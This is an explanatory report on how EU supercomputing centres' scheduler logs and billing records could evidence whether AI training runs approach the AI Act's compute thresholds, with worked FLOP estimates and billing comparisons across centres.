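# Supercomputing centre usage records as evidence for notifying large AI training runs

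## Which training runs must be notified to the EU AI Office, and by whom?

Public supercomputing centres record, job by job, which project used which part of the machine and for how long, so that they can charge each project for the computing time it was awarded. Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act, in force since August 2024), the heaviest duties for AI models fall on developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Machine time is a rough measure of arithmetic, so a centre's records might show that a training run is nearing this threshold, early enough for the developer to notify the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such developers. The figures would also come from someone other than the developer.

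### Operations, chips and hours

During training, software feeds a model large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. A chip running nonstop at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so developers of large models spread the work over thousands of chips.

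Those chips are accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Several of them sit together in one server, called a node, and a fast network joins many nodes into one machine. Centres budget computing time in node-hours (one node reserved for one hour) or accelerator-hours (one accelerator reserved for one hour). On a machine with four accelerators per node, one node-hour equals four accelerator-hours. Neither unit measures how many operations a chip performs, so a chip that idles for half of a reserved hour uses as much of its project's allocation as one that computes throughout.

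Public supercomputing centres, such as the EU co-funded Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Munich, run their machines largely on public money and share them among outside users, most of them researchers. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) co-funds supercomputers and grants time on them. Its remit now includes "AI factories", sites that combine an AI supercomputer with a data centre and support staff. According to the Council of the EU's *Boosting AI with supercomputers*, EU money can cover up to half of a host's costs of buying and running such a machine, and a regulation of June 2024 opened the factories to private users, including start-ups. In January 2026 the Council also provided for "gigafactories", much larger sites that would make larger training runs possible on publicly funded machines.

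To get computing time, an AI project responds to a call from EuroHPC, describing its work and the hours it needs. Reviewers assess the request, and a successful project receives an allocation, which is a budget of hours on a particular machine for a fixed period. National bodies such as GENCI in France run their own calls for national machines, and countries that help pay for a EuroHPC machine distribute their own share of its time.

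### The lines at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act's rules for models apply to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That definition has no numerical threshold, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A one-billion-parameter model trained on a very large dataset would need roughly that much.

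The guidelines do not bind providers, and the 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. So does a weather model of the same size, because it generates neither language nor pictures. Supercomputing centres host a great deal of weather and physics work, and total hours alone cannot distinguish a weather model from a language model. The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation, having decided that some of the smaller models among its reference examples were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Academic groups and research non-profits, which are typical users of public supercomputers, had built these models for research only.

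The Act itself sets the higher threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

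For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative training compute, which generally includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities: the main training run (pre-training), later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that the developer keeps private. A project could therefore use a large part of its computing hours on work that counts toward the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one.

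Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a provider may try to rebut. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. How well training compute tracks risk is disputed. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities, and a 2025 study for its Joint Research Centre advised raising the EU threshold to 10^26.

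### The provider notifies

Article 52(1), as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*, requires "the relevant provider" of a model to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will be met. A provider may therefore have to notify during training, or before it starts. In the Commission's reading, the notification should give the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it.

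The Act does not require a supercomputing centre or a commercial cloud company to count a customer's operations, or to tell the AI Office that the customer is approaching 10^25 FLOP.

Under the Act, a provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. If one organisation commissions a model and another trains it, the one that commissions and releases it is the provider. The Commission usually treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider, but it may treat the consortium itself as the provider. Large public projects are often run by consortia, so the organisation named on an allocation may not be the one that must notify. A centre that owns the machine is the provider, and so owes the notification, only if it also develops the model, or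 has it developed, and releases it itself.

The duty also depends on whether the provider places the model on the EU market or plans to. A provider places a model on that market when it first makes the model available there in the course of a commercial activity, which can include offering it as a free download from a public repository. Models used only for research, development or prototyping before release fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model. A university group could therefore use 2×10^25 FLOP on a public machine, keep the model in the laboratory and not have to notify, while a company that used the same number of hours and planned a release would. The Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market wherever they are based.

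Runs well below 10^25 FLOP can trigger the duty too. Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change is significant, and the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modified one does as well, and the modifier must notify. Where the modifier neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it, a third of the legal line takes its place:

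10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

A project that further trains an openly released model with systemic risk on a public machine could therefore owe a notification after using a third of the computation that would trigger one for a model built from scratch. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications met its test, but it expected the number to grow. Anyone who checks usage records only against the 10^25 threshold would miss these cases.

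If a provider does not notify the Commission of a model, Article 52(1) allows the Commission to designate the model once it "becomes aware" of it. The wording does not specify how, so the Commission could in principle learn of the model from a centre's records, as well as from information that the AI Office can demand from providers.

### The duty to document compute

A separate duty in Article 53 to keep technical documentation covers far more models, because it applies to general-purpose models whether or not they carry systemic risk. Annex XI, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the documentation to include the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources used. For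 a model trained at a public centre, the usage records are an obvious source for the training time and a starting point for the compute and energy figures.

The provider keeps this documentation up to date and gives it to the AI Office or a national authority only when asked. Here too, the Act puts no obligation on the centre.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from many of these duties. If a provider releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, its architecture and information on its use, it does not have to draw up technical documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

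The Commission interprets the conditions strictly. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. Charging for access to the model also ends the exemption.

The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers must notify and document them even if they release them openly. Below 10^25 FLOP, the exemption removes the only duty to keep a compute figure on file for the authorities. Publicly funded projects often release their models openly, so for many models trained on public machines, the centre's usage record may be the only systematic account of computing use that anyone has to keep. Their providers still have reason to track the total, because the Commission expects every provider whose first estimate falls below the threshold to monitor compute throughout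 the model's life.

### The 2026 amendment and the date of the first fines

The July 2026 amendment to the Act did not change these provisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, to December 2027 and August 2028. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it replaces only Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. It leaves unchanged Articles 51 to 55, Annex XI, Article 101 (which sets the fines), and the definitions of a provider and of a general-purpose model. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

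The amendment also keeps the Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The threshold could therefore change without new legislation, and any system that compares usage records with it would then need updating.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers that had already placed a model on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, took effect only on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) also reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below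 €500 million, which includes most start-ups.

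## What does a supercomputing centre record about each job?

A centre gets information about a project's computing from three sources. The project's application describes the planned work and the hours requested. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to nodes, logs which nodes each job held and for how long. Sensors in the nodes can also measure what the chips did during that time, such as how much power they drew. The scheduler's log is the most complete of these sources because centres use it to charge projects.

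### The application and the budget

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) reserves part of its Alps supercomputer for AI projects. Under CSCS's *Machine Learning Platform project policies*, each project's entry includes an identifier, a title, the principal investigators, the scientific fields, a start date, a duration, and budgets for storage and computing time. Investigators must register with an institutional email address, which ties the budget to an organisation. Small projects typically receive up to 32,000 GPU-hours for six months, and large ones about 500,000 or more for a year. The entry does not include the planned number of operations or whether the investigators plan to release a model, although a proposal may include both.

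The Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany lets applicants state their request either in core-hours (one processor core for one hour) or in units of 10^18 FLOP, according to its *Apply for computing time*. Jülich introduced the second unit because a core-hour on one part of its machines delivers far more computing power than a core-hour on another, so adding them up made no sense. It converts between the two units using the hardware's theoretical peak performance. But it grants and accounts for time on these systems only in core-hours.

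Jülich Supercomputing Centre has also published awards in FLOP. Its *New GCS Large-Scale Projects Started in May 2022* (2022) lists awards totalling 295×10^21 FLOP per year for five projects on JUWELS. That figure assumes the chips run at peak performance for every hour granted, so it is an upper limit on the projects' computation. The organisers of an AI competition used hours instead for the newer JUPITER, the first European machine to pass 10^18 FLOP/s, offering about 15 million GPU-hours (AIwire, 2025).

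A project's budget is a poor guide to how much computing time it uses. At CSCS, a small project can run low-priority jobs before its official start date, and its budget counts usage only from that date. A project that uses up its budget early can keep running at low priority when the machine has spare capacity, up to one more month's worth of budget. That adds as much as 8% for a twelve-month project. Many projects also finish with unused hours.

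Totals across projects are even less informative. EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *The EuroHPC Supercomputing Infrastructure* puts the time awarded on EuroHPC machines since 2021 at about 145 million node-hours, shared among 2,334 projects. Those machines have roughly 15,600 nodes without accelerators and 7,900 with them, and the total counts a node-hour on either kind equally.

### One job in the scheduler's log

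Once a project has its budget, a member logs in and submits a job, which is a script that names the program to run, the number of nodes and the time needed. Slurm is the most common scheduler on these machines. CSCS's guide *Slurm* explains that every job carries a project label so that the centre knows which budget to reduce. Someone who belongs to several projects chooses the label when submitting.

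A large training run appears in the log as a series of jobs. On LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland, a job on the main GPU partition can last at most two days and use at most 1,024 nodes, according to LUMI's *Slurm partitions*. The usual limit on Alps is 24 hours. The training program therefore saves the model's state at intervals, and each new job continues from the last saved copy. A 30-day run needs at least 15 jobs on LUMI and 30 on Alps.

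The log entry below is an invented example for a project with a budget of one million GPU-hours on a machine with four accelerators per node. Its field names come from SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the command that reads Slurm's job records.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| JobID | 730214 |
| Account | p0417 |
| User | akovacs |
| JobName | pretrain_07 |
| AllocNodes | 256 |
| AllocTRES | gres/gpu=1024, node=256 |
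| Start | 2026-03-02T14:00:00 |
| End | 2026-03-03T14:00:00 |
| State | TIMEOUT |
| ExitCode | 0:0 |
| Restarts | 1 |
| ConsumedEnergy | 50G |

JobID identifies the job, Account is the project charged for it, and User is the person who submitted it. The job name, "pretrain_07", suggests the main training run of a language model, but the user could have typed anything. AllocNodes and AllocTRES show that Slurm allocated 256 nodes and 1,024 accelerators to the job. "TRES" stands for trackable resources, and "gres/gpu" is Slurm's label for GPUs. Slurm records the amounts the user requested in separate fields.

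The start and end times are 24 hours apart, which gives the job's share of the budget:

256 nodes × 24 hours = 6,144 node-hours

6,144 node-hours × 4 accelerators = 24,576 accelerator-hours

That is about 2.5% of the project's million hours, and thirty such jobs would use about 737,000.

TIMEOUT means that Slurm stopped the job at its time limit. This is routine in a long training run, because the next job continues from the saved state. The exit code, 0:0, shows no error. Slurm has other labels for jobs that finish by themselves (COMPLETED), crash (FAILED), lose a node (NODE_FAIL) or are stopped by someone (CANCELLED). A job with any of these labels may have done many hours of useful training. An analyst who added up only the jobs marked COMPLETED would leave this one out.

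The restart count shows that Slurm put this job back in the queue once, perhaps because a node broke down. If the first attempt ran for five hours on the same 256 nodes, it used another 5,120 accelerator-hours. Slurm files that attempt as a separate record under the same job number, and the sacct command shows only the latest record unless the user asks for duplicates. A default query would then miss about 17% of the accelerator-hours the job used. The second attempt may have started from a state saved during the first, repeating only the work done after that save.

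ConsumedEnergy is the only line in the entry that reflects what the hardware did during the job. It comes up again below, with the other chip measurements.

Slurm stores much more than these twelve fields, including the names of the nodes, the working directory and the full command that launched the job. Centres can also choose to keep the job script. None of the fields holds a count of operations. The script and command may help distinguish training from other work, which matters when a project trains several models.

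Slurm records the number of GPUs a job uses only if the centre has added GPUs to the list of tracked resources. By default, it tracks processors, memory, nodes, energy and a few other resources, as SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)* explains. If GPUs are not tracked, an analyst can still work out their number from the node count, provided that jobs take whole nodes.

Each job has an entry from early on, with the end time blank until the job stops, so a centre can add up a project's hours while training continues. Administrators can see every job. Ordinary users see only their own by default, and the centre can restrict their access further.

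Some centres use software other than Slurm. The Hunter machine at HLRS in Stuttgart uses the scheduler PBSPro, according to the centre's *Batch System PBSPro (Hunter)*. LUMI offers a service built on Kubernetes beside its Slurm partitions. Kubernetes, which is common in commercial clouds, runs programs in isolated packages called containers and has no built-in equivalent of Slurm's accounting database. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking writes that "Slurm is not the king" on its coming AI supercomputers, and lists Kubernetes, containers and virtual machines for them. Centres that run AI training this way will have to build comparable records themselves.

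### From the log to the charge

The scheduler can also calculate billing units for each job. The centre gives each resource a weight, and Slurm multiplies the amount the job held by that weight. In SchedMD's example, a job holds one processor and 8 GB of memory, with weights of 1 per processor and 0.25 per GB. If Slurm adds the weighted amounts, the total is 1 + 2 = 3 units. If the centre sets Slurm to count only the largest weighted amount on the node, the total is 2. If a centre sets no weights, Slurm bills by the number of processors, even for a job that uses GPUs. A billing total therefore means little without the centre's settings for the period when the job ran.

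CINECA's *Introduction HPC Resources* sets out the formula for Leonardo, a EuroHPC machine in Italy:

billed hours = time × nodes × share of each node reserved × processor cores per node

The share is the largest fraction of any one resource that the job reserved. CINECA gives the example of a job that reserves one node, with four of its 32 cores and all four of its GPUs, for three hours but finishes in two. Because the job reserved every GPU, the share is 1, and the charge is 2 × 1 × 1 × 32 = 64 CPU-hours. The third hour is not charged because the formula uses the time the job actually ran.

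The same number of CPU-hours can correspond to different numbers of accelerator-hours. A job that reserved a single GPU but all of the node's memory for two hours would also count as 64 CPU-hours, with a quarter of the accelerator-hours. This hardly matters for AI training on whole nodes, but if a project mixes training with data preparation, its accelerator-hours cannot be calculated from the CPU-hour total alone.

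The problem is larger at Discoverer+, a GPU cluster in Bulgaria. Discoverer's *SLURM GPU billing* describes two counters for each project, one for GPU time and one for billing units. A job with one GPU and a proportional share of its node's processors and memory is charged 66.18 billing units a minute, including 1.00 for the GPU and 64.25 for memory. The centre weights memory heavily because a job that takes all of a node's memory prevents others from using the node's remaining GPUs. With the same billing budget, one project might get 5,000 GPU-hours, while another that takes a whole node's memory for each GPU would get about 640. The GPU counter is therefore the relevant one for measuring training compute.

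All these schemes count idle time the same as busy time. IT4Innovations' *Resource Accounting Policy*, which covers the Czech machine Karolina, states that accounting runs whenever Slurm has allocated nodes, "regardless of whether the nodes are actually used for any calculation". Unused advance reservations also use up a project's node-hours. On Alps, a user who forgets to release nodes reserved for interactive work keeps using up the project's budget. A crashed program that hangs until its time limit also uses up budget. In all these cases, the log includes accelerator-hours in which little or no training took place.

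Centres also adjust the totals for reasons unrelated to computing. CSCS expects projects to spend their credit fairly evenly and takes away part of what they leave unused. For a project of a million GPU-hours over twelve months, the expected use in the first month is about 83,300 GPU-hours, and the minimum is 15% lower, about 70,800. If the team uses only 20,000, it forfeits the 50,800 shortfall and CSCS counts the full 70,800 against the budget, so the account shows more than three times the computing that took place.

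On Leonardo, the adjustment once went the other way. CINECA's *Leonardo* (2024) reports that after a fault in March 2024 produced abnormal values, the centre set the budget consumed by every job that ended between 21 and 28 March to zero. Some of those jobs had run normally. A large training run with jobs that ended in that period would look smaller in the project's balance than it was. The entries for individual jobs are therefore a better source for counting hours than the account balance.

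### Why one GPU-hour is not always one GPU-hour

LUMI is the clearest example of a centre whose job log and billing records count GPUs differently. Its accelerators are AMD MI250X modules, each containing two separate computing dies. Slurm counts each die as one GPU, according to the training notes *Slurm* (2024), but LUMI's *Billing policy* defines a GPU-hour as one whole module used for an hour. A job that runs on four nodes for 24 hours is therefore billed as 384 GPU-hours, while Slurm's log shows 32 GPUs for 24 hours, or 768. Multiplying the log's figure by the speed of a full module would double the estimate of training compute, and multiplying the billed hours by the speed of one die would halve it.

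Whole-node charging has a similar effect on small jobs. On LUMI's main GPU partition, a job that needs one die is still charged for all four modules. On partitions where a job can take part of a node, using a large share of the memory can raise the charge instead. One die for 24 hours is normally charged as 12 GPU-hours, but as 24 if the job also takes 128 GB of memory. GWDG, the computing centre in Göttingen, warns users about whole-node charging in *Accounting Core-h*, where two GPUs for ten hours are charged as 3,000 core-hours on a shared partition and 6,000 on one that allocates only whole nodes.

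Core-hours cause the most confusion, because each centre sets its own exchange rate between a processor core and a GPU. Göttingen counts a GPU-hour on that shared partition as 150 core-hours. In Greece, GRNET's *Billing Policy* for the ARIS machine counts an hour on an Nvidia A100 as 32, while Leonardo's formula makes an hour on its own version of the A100 worth only 8. If jobs pay for nothing but GPUs, 9,600 core-hours would buy:

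- 1,200 GPU-hours on Leonardo
- 300 on ARIS
- 64 at Göttingen

These rates also change over time. RWTH Aachen used to bill a GPU-hour as 24 core-hours and now counts GPU-hours separately, according to its *Introduction to computing time*. IT4Innovations switched from normalised core-hours to plain node-hours. Finland's national centre, CSC, uses its own billing units, and its *HPC billing* sets a GPU-hour at 200 of them.

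The table compares the charge for a complete GPU node for one hour.

| Centre | Machine | Charge per node per hour | Accelerators in the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | LUMI | 4 GPU-hours | 4 modules (8 "GPUs" in Slurm) |
| CINECA | Leonardo | 32 CPU-hours | 4 |
| CSCS | Alps | 1 node-hour, or 4 GPU-hours | 4 |
| IT4Innovations | Karolina | 1 node-hour | 8 |
| Discoverer | Discoverer+ | 8 GPU-hours, plus billing units | 8 |
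| GWDG | Grete | 600 core-hours | 4 |

A node-hour on Karolina thus contains twice as many accelerator-hours as one on Alps, and the chips differ. Each JUPITER node has four GH200 chips, each combining a GPU with a 72-core processor (von St. Vieth, *JUPITER*, 2025). If Jülich applied its core-hour accounting to JUPITER, it would record one accelerator-hour as 72 core-hours, adding another conversion rate.

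For a job on whole nodes, the number of nodes, the elapsed time and the type of node are still enough to calculate the accelerator-hours at any of these centres, whatever unit the project's account uses. Converting accelerator-hours to FLOP also requires the chip's speed and the share of that speed the training program achieved, which the log doesn't record.

### What the chips did

If a centre adds GPUs to the resources that Slurm tracks, Slurm also records how busy they are and how much of their memory is in use. For each step of a job, the log keeps the average, lowest and highest values across the step's processes, not a full history. Slurm samples running programs every 30 seconds by default, but a centre can change the interval.

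On Nvidia chips, the standard "busy" figure is the share of time in which the chip was running any program, however little arithmetic that program did. A chip can be busy 100% of the time and still perform only a third of the operations it is capable of. The figure helps to find hours when the accelerators sat idle, for example because of a hung job or a forgotten reservation, but it does not measure the share of possible operations performed, which an estimate of training compute requires.

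Energy use provides a second check. In the invented entry, 50 billion joules over 24 hours and 256 nodes is about 2.3 kilowatts per node, or roughly 565 watts for each of the node's four accelerators. If the machine used the same GH200 chips as Alps, which CSCS caps at about 660 watts each, the job would have averaged about 86% of the cap. Idle chips draw far less, so the accelerators were probably working for most of the day. The energy reading does not show what they were computing or how efficiently. On a GH200, it also includes the processor, which gets power before the accelerator does.

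Both measurements have gaps. SchedMD warns that the energy figure reflects a job's real consumption only if the job had its nodes to itself, which large training jobs normally do. The centre must also have installed a plug-in that reads the power sensors. For some other usage fields, sacct prints a zero when the operating system supplies no data, which looks the same as no activity. Utilisation also appears as zero if a query leaves out the job's individual steps. An analyst who finds a zero should check the centre's settings before concluding that the chips were idle.

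Many centres also run monitoring systems, separate from Slurm, that record power, temperature and chip activity for their engineers. Commercial clouds hold comparable information. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that computing providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, and that this is probably enough to estimate how much compute a workload consumed. They think providers cannot determine finer details, such as the type of training data, without access to the customer's code and data.

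### How long the data last, and the final report

By default, Slurm's database keeps job records indefinitely. A centre can set an age at which the database deletes them, and many have reason to, because a busy machine produces millions of entries. Even then, the database keeps summary totals for each project, which show the hours used but not which jobs used them. A centre can also write the log to a plain text file, and how long that lasts depends on how the centre manages its files. Detailed sensor readings take up much more space than job entries, so centres tend to thin them out or delete them sooner.

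CSCS stops backing up a project's files in long-term storage as soon as the project expires, and deletes them three months later. Those files include the training program's logs and saved copies of the model, which could show what a job was computing. After that, the centre may still have a record that project p0417 used 1,024 accelerators for a day in March 2026, but the project's members would have the evidence of what it trained, if they kept it.

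Funding bodies and centres commonly ask for a final report when an allocation ends. These reports mainly cover what the project achieved, what it published and how it used its time. The project's members write them, so any figure for training compute would be the developer's own estimate. A centre can check the reported hours against its log, but it has no record of its own for checking an operation count.

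## How are accelerator-hours converted into training compute?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider can estimate training compute by multiplying the time its chips ran by the speed at which they worked (the hardware-based estimate). It can also calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data (the architecture-based estimate), or use another method. A supercomputing centre's records supply figures only for the hardware-based estimate.

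### The hardware-based formula

Every accelerator has a peak performance, the highest FLOP/s its maker says it can reach in a given number format. If N accelerators ran at a peak of H FLOP/s for L seconds, they would perform N × L × H operations. Real training falls well short of that, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. The formula therefore includes utilisation, U, the share of peak performance that the run achieved:

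C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP.

| Term | Meaning | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of accelerators | The scheduler's log |
| L | Time they ran, in seconds | The scheduler's log |
| H | Peak FLOP/s of one accelerator | The chip's datasheet, for the number format used |
| U | Share of the peak achieved | Not in the log |

If a run uses different numbers of chips at different times, the Commission applies the formula to each period and adds the results. Adding up accelerator-hours job by job gives the same total, provided the analyst takes the hours from the job log rather than from billing units, which differ between centres.

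In one of the Commission's own examples, a developer reported that a model with one billion parameters took 370,000 hours on H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The Commission took a peak of 989×10^12 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%:

370,000 hours × 3,600 = 1.332×10^9 accelerator-seconds

1.332×10^9 × 989×10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.59×10^23 FLOP

The guidelines give this as 6.5×10^23 FLOP, which is well above the indicative line of 10^23 for general-purpose models and about a fifteenth of the 10^25 threshold. The Commission assumed the 50% rather than measuring it. The same hours would give 2.6×10^23 FLOP at 20% and 7.9×10^23 at 60%.

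The hypothetical project in the previous section used about 737,000 accelerator-hours over thirty day-long jobs. On H100s at 35% utilisation, that comes to 9.2×10^23 FLOP.

### Peak performance depends on the number format

A chip has several peak speeds, depending on how many bits it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise. Each halving of the number of bits typically doubles the operations per second, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The study describes 16-bit training as the industry standard and 8-bit training as promising.

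Peak speeds on datasheets can be twice the peak for ordinary ("dense") training. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing centre's page on the chip, lists 1,979×10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958×10^12 for 8-bit, both marked "with sparsity". These figures assume that half the values are zeros, arranged in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. For dense training both figures halve, to about 989×10^12 and 1,979×10^12. An analyst who uses 1,979×10^12, the dense 8-bit peak, for dense 16-bit training therefore doubles the estimate.

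The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. A run in 8-bit arithmetic therefore accumulates FLOP about twice as fast as a 16-bit run on the same chips at the same utilisation, although the scheduler's log looks the same for both. Erben and colleagues provide some technical support for this rule, reporting that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of FLOP in 16-bit.

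Many programs mix number formats within a run. When a chip uses several formats and the work done in each can't be separated, Erben and colleagues recommend using the chip's peak rate for the shortest format. This may overstate the total, but a centre monitoring for a threshold would rather raise a false alarm than miss a run that crosses it.

For runs on mixed hardware, the guidelines average the chips' peak performance, weighted by the number of each type. A run on 3,000 H100s and 1,000 A100s, which peak at 312×10^12 FLOP/s, would have an average H of about 820×10^12 FLOP/s. H must always be the peak for the same unit that N counts, which needs care on LUMI because Slurm and the billing records count GPUs differently.

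### How many hours make 10^25 FLOP?

At peak in 16-bit arithmetic, one H100 performs about 3.56×10^18 FLOP in an hour. Turning the formula round gives the number of hours that 10^25 FLOP requires. At 50% utilisation:

10^25 ÷ (3.56×10^18 × 0.5) ≈ 5.6 million accelerator-hours

The table gives the result for three Nvidia chips, in millions of accelerator-hours. The newest, the B300, has a dense 16-bit peak of 2,250×10^12 FLOP/s.

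| Chip and format | At full peak | 50% | 35% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 8.9 | 17.8 | 25.4 | 44.5 |
| H100, 16-bit | 2.8 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| B300, 16-bit | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 |

The "full peak" column is the most useful for a centre that knows only the hours. No run can exceed its chips' peak, so a 16-bit run with fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours cannot have reached 10^25 FLOP. If the centre cannot rule out 8-bit arithmetic, the minimum is 1.4 million hours. Where the threshold for a modified model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, a 16-bit run needs at least about 0.94 million hours to reach it.

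Developers already use this test. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, puts the larger model's training compute at about 4.6×10^23 FLOP, based on 88,000 accelerator-hours on Nvidia B200 chips. With utilisation (U) set to 1, the same hours give 7.1×10^23 FLOP. Both figures are more than ten times below the systemic-risk threshold, so an error in the utilisation estimate would not change the model's legal class.

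A centre can use accelerator-hours alone to show that a run stayed below 10^25 FLOP, but it needs some evidence about utilisation to show that a run exceeded that threshold. Ten million H100-hours, for example, would exceed it at 35% utilisation but not at 20%.

The table also shows that a fixed limit in hours would not work across accelerator types. At 50% utilisation, H100s doing 16-bit work would reach 10^25 FLOP in 5.6 million accelerator-hours. B300s would take fewer than half as many hours, and A100s more than three times as many.

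### "GPU utilisation" is not U

Monitoring tools show a percentage labelled "GPU utilisation", the same term the Commission uses for U. The tools' figure is the busy-time measure from the previous section, which can be far higher than U.

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured both achieved arithmetic and busy time in almost 3,000 short training runs, each on a single chip, across six types of GPU. They varied the batch size, the number of training examples the chip processes at once. With a batch of one, the chips achieved around 1% of their peak arithmetic, while the busy-time figure on the Nvidia chips was 40–55%. With a batch of 128, the chips achieved 28–44% of peak and the busy-time figure levelled off near 90%. On AMD's MI210, the busy-time figure was 100% at every batch size. A provider who put 90% into the formula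 for a run that achieved 40% would overstate its training compute by a factor of 2.25.

The quantity the formula needs is model FLOP utilisation (MFU). Developers work it out from the speed at which the model gets through training data, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × H)

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters trains on 1,024 H100s and processes 900,000 tokens a second. Each token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (the next sub-section explains why), or 4.2×10^11 FLOP in total.

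900,000 × 4.2×10^11 = 3.78×10^17 FLOP/s achieved

1,024 × 989×10^12 = 1.01×10^18 FLOP/s at peak

MFU is then about 37%. The chips' peak performance comes from a datasheet, but the tokens per second appear only in the training program's log, and the parameter count appears only in the developer's files.

Typical values vary. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s. In a two-week review of some of Nvidia's own GPU clusters, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues found an average of about 20% for training, below the 35–50% they consider healthy (*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, 2026).

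U also has to cover the same hours as L. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady-state pre-training. After each restart the program took time to get back up to speed, which lowered the average over all training steps to 18%. Multiplying every hour in a scheduler's log by 21% would overstate this run's compute by about 17%, and by more if the log included time before the first step or after a crash. The effect can be smaller. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures every three hours reduced utilisation in Llama 3's training by only about 1%.

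The value of U can determine which legal category a model falls into. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the language model EngGPT2 took about 250,000 A100-hours. The paper multiplies the average speed achieved in each phase by that phase's hours to get 5.7×10^22 FLOP, which implies an overall utilisation of about 20%. At the 50% that the Commission assumed in its own examples, the same hours would give 1.4×10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 threshold.

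### Could a centre measure U itself?

Software can report the wrong MFU because it relies on hand-written formulas for the number of operations per token, and old formulas can be wrong for new model designs. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 GPUs that reported an MFU of 54%, while the chips' own counters indicated 26%. The training software had miscounted the operations in a part of the model that works on compressed data. A compute estimate based on the reported figure would have been more than double the correct value.

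The counters they used are available on any recent Nvidia GPU and need no access to the user's code. AI training consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication, which these chips perform in dedicated circuits called tensor cores. One counter gives the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were working. The chip also reports its clock speed, which drops when it gets hot or reaches its power limit. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of utilisation:

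U ≈ share of cycles with tensor cores active × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

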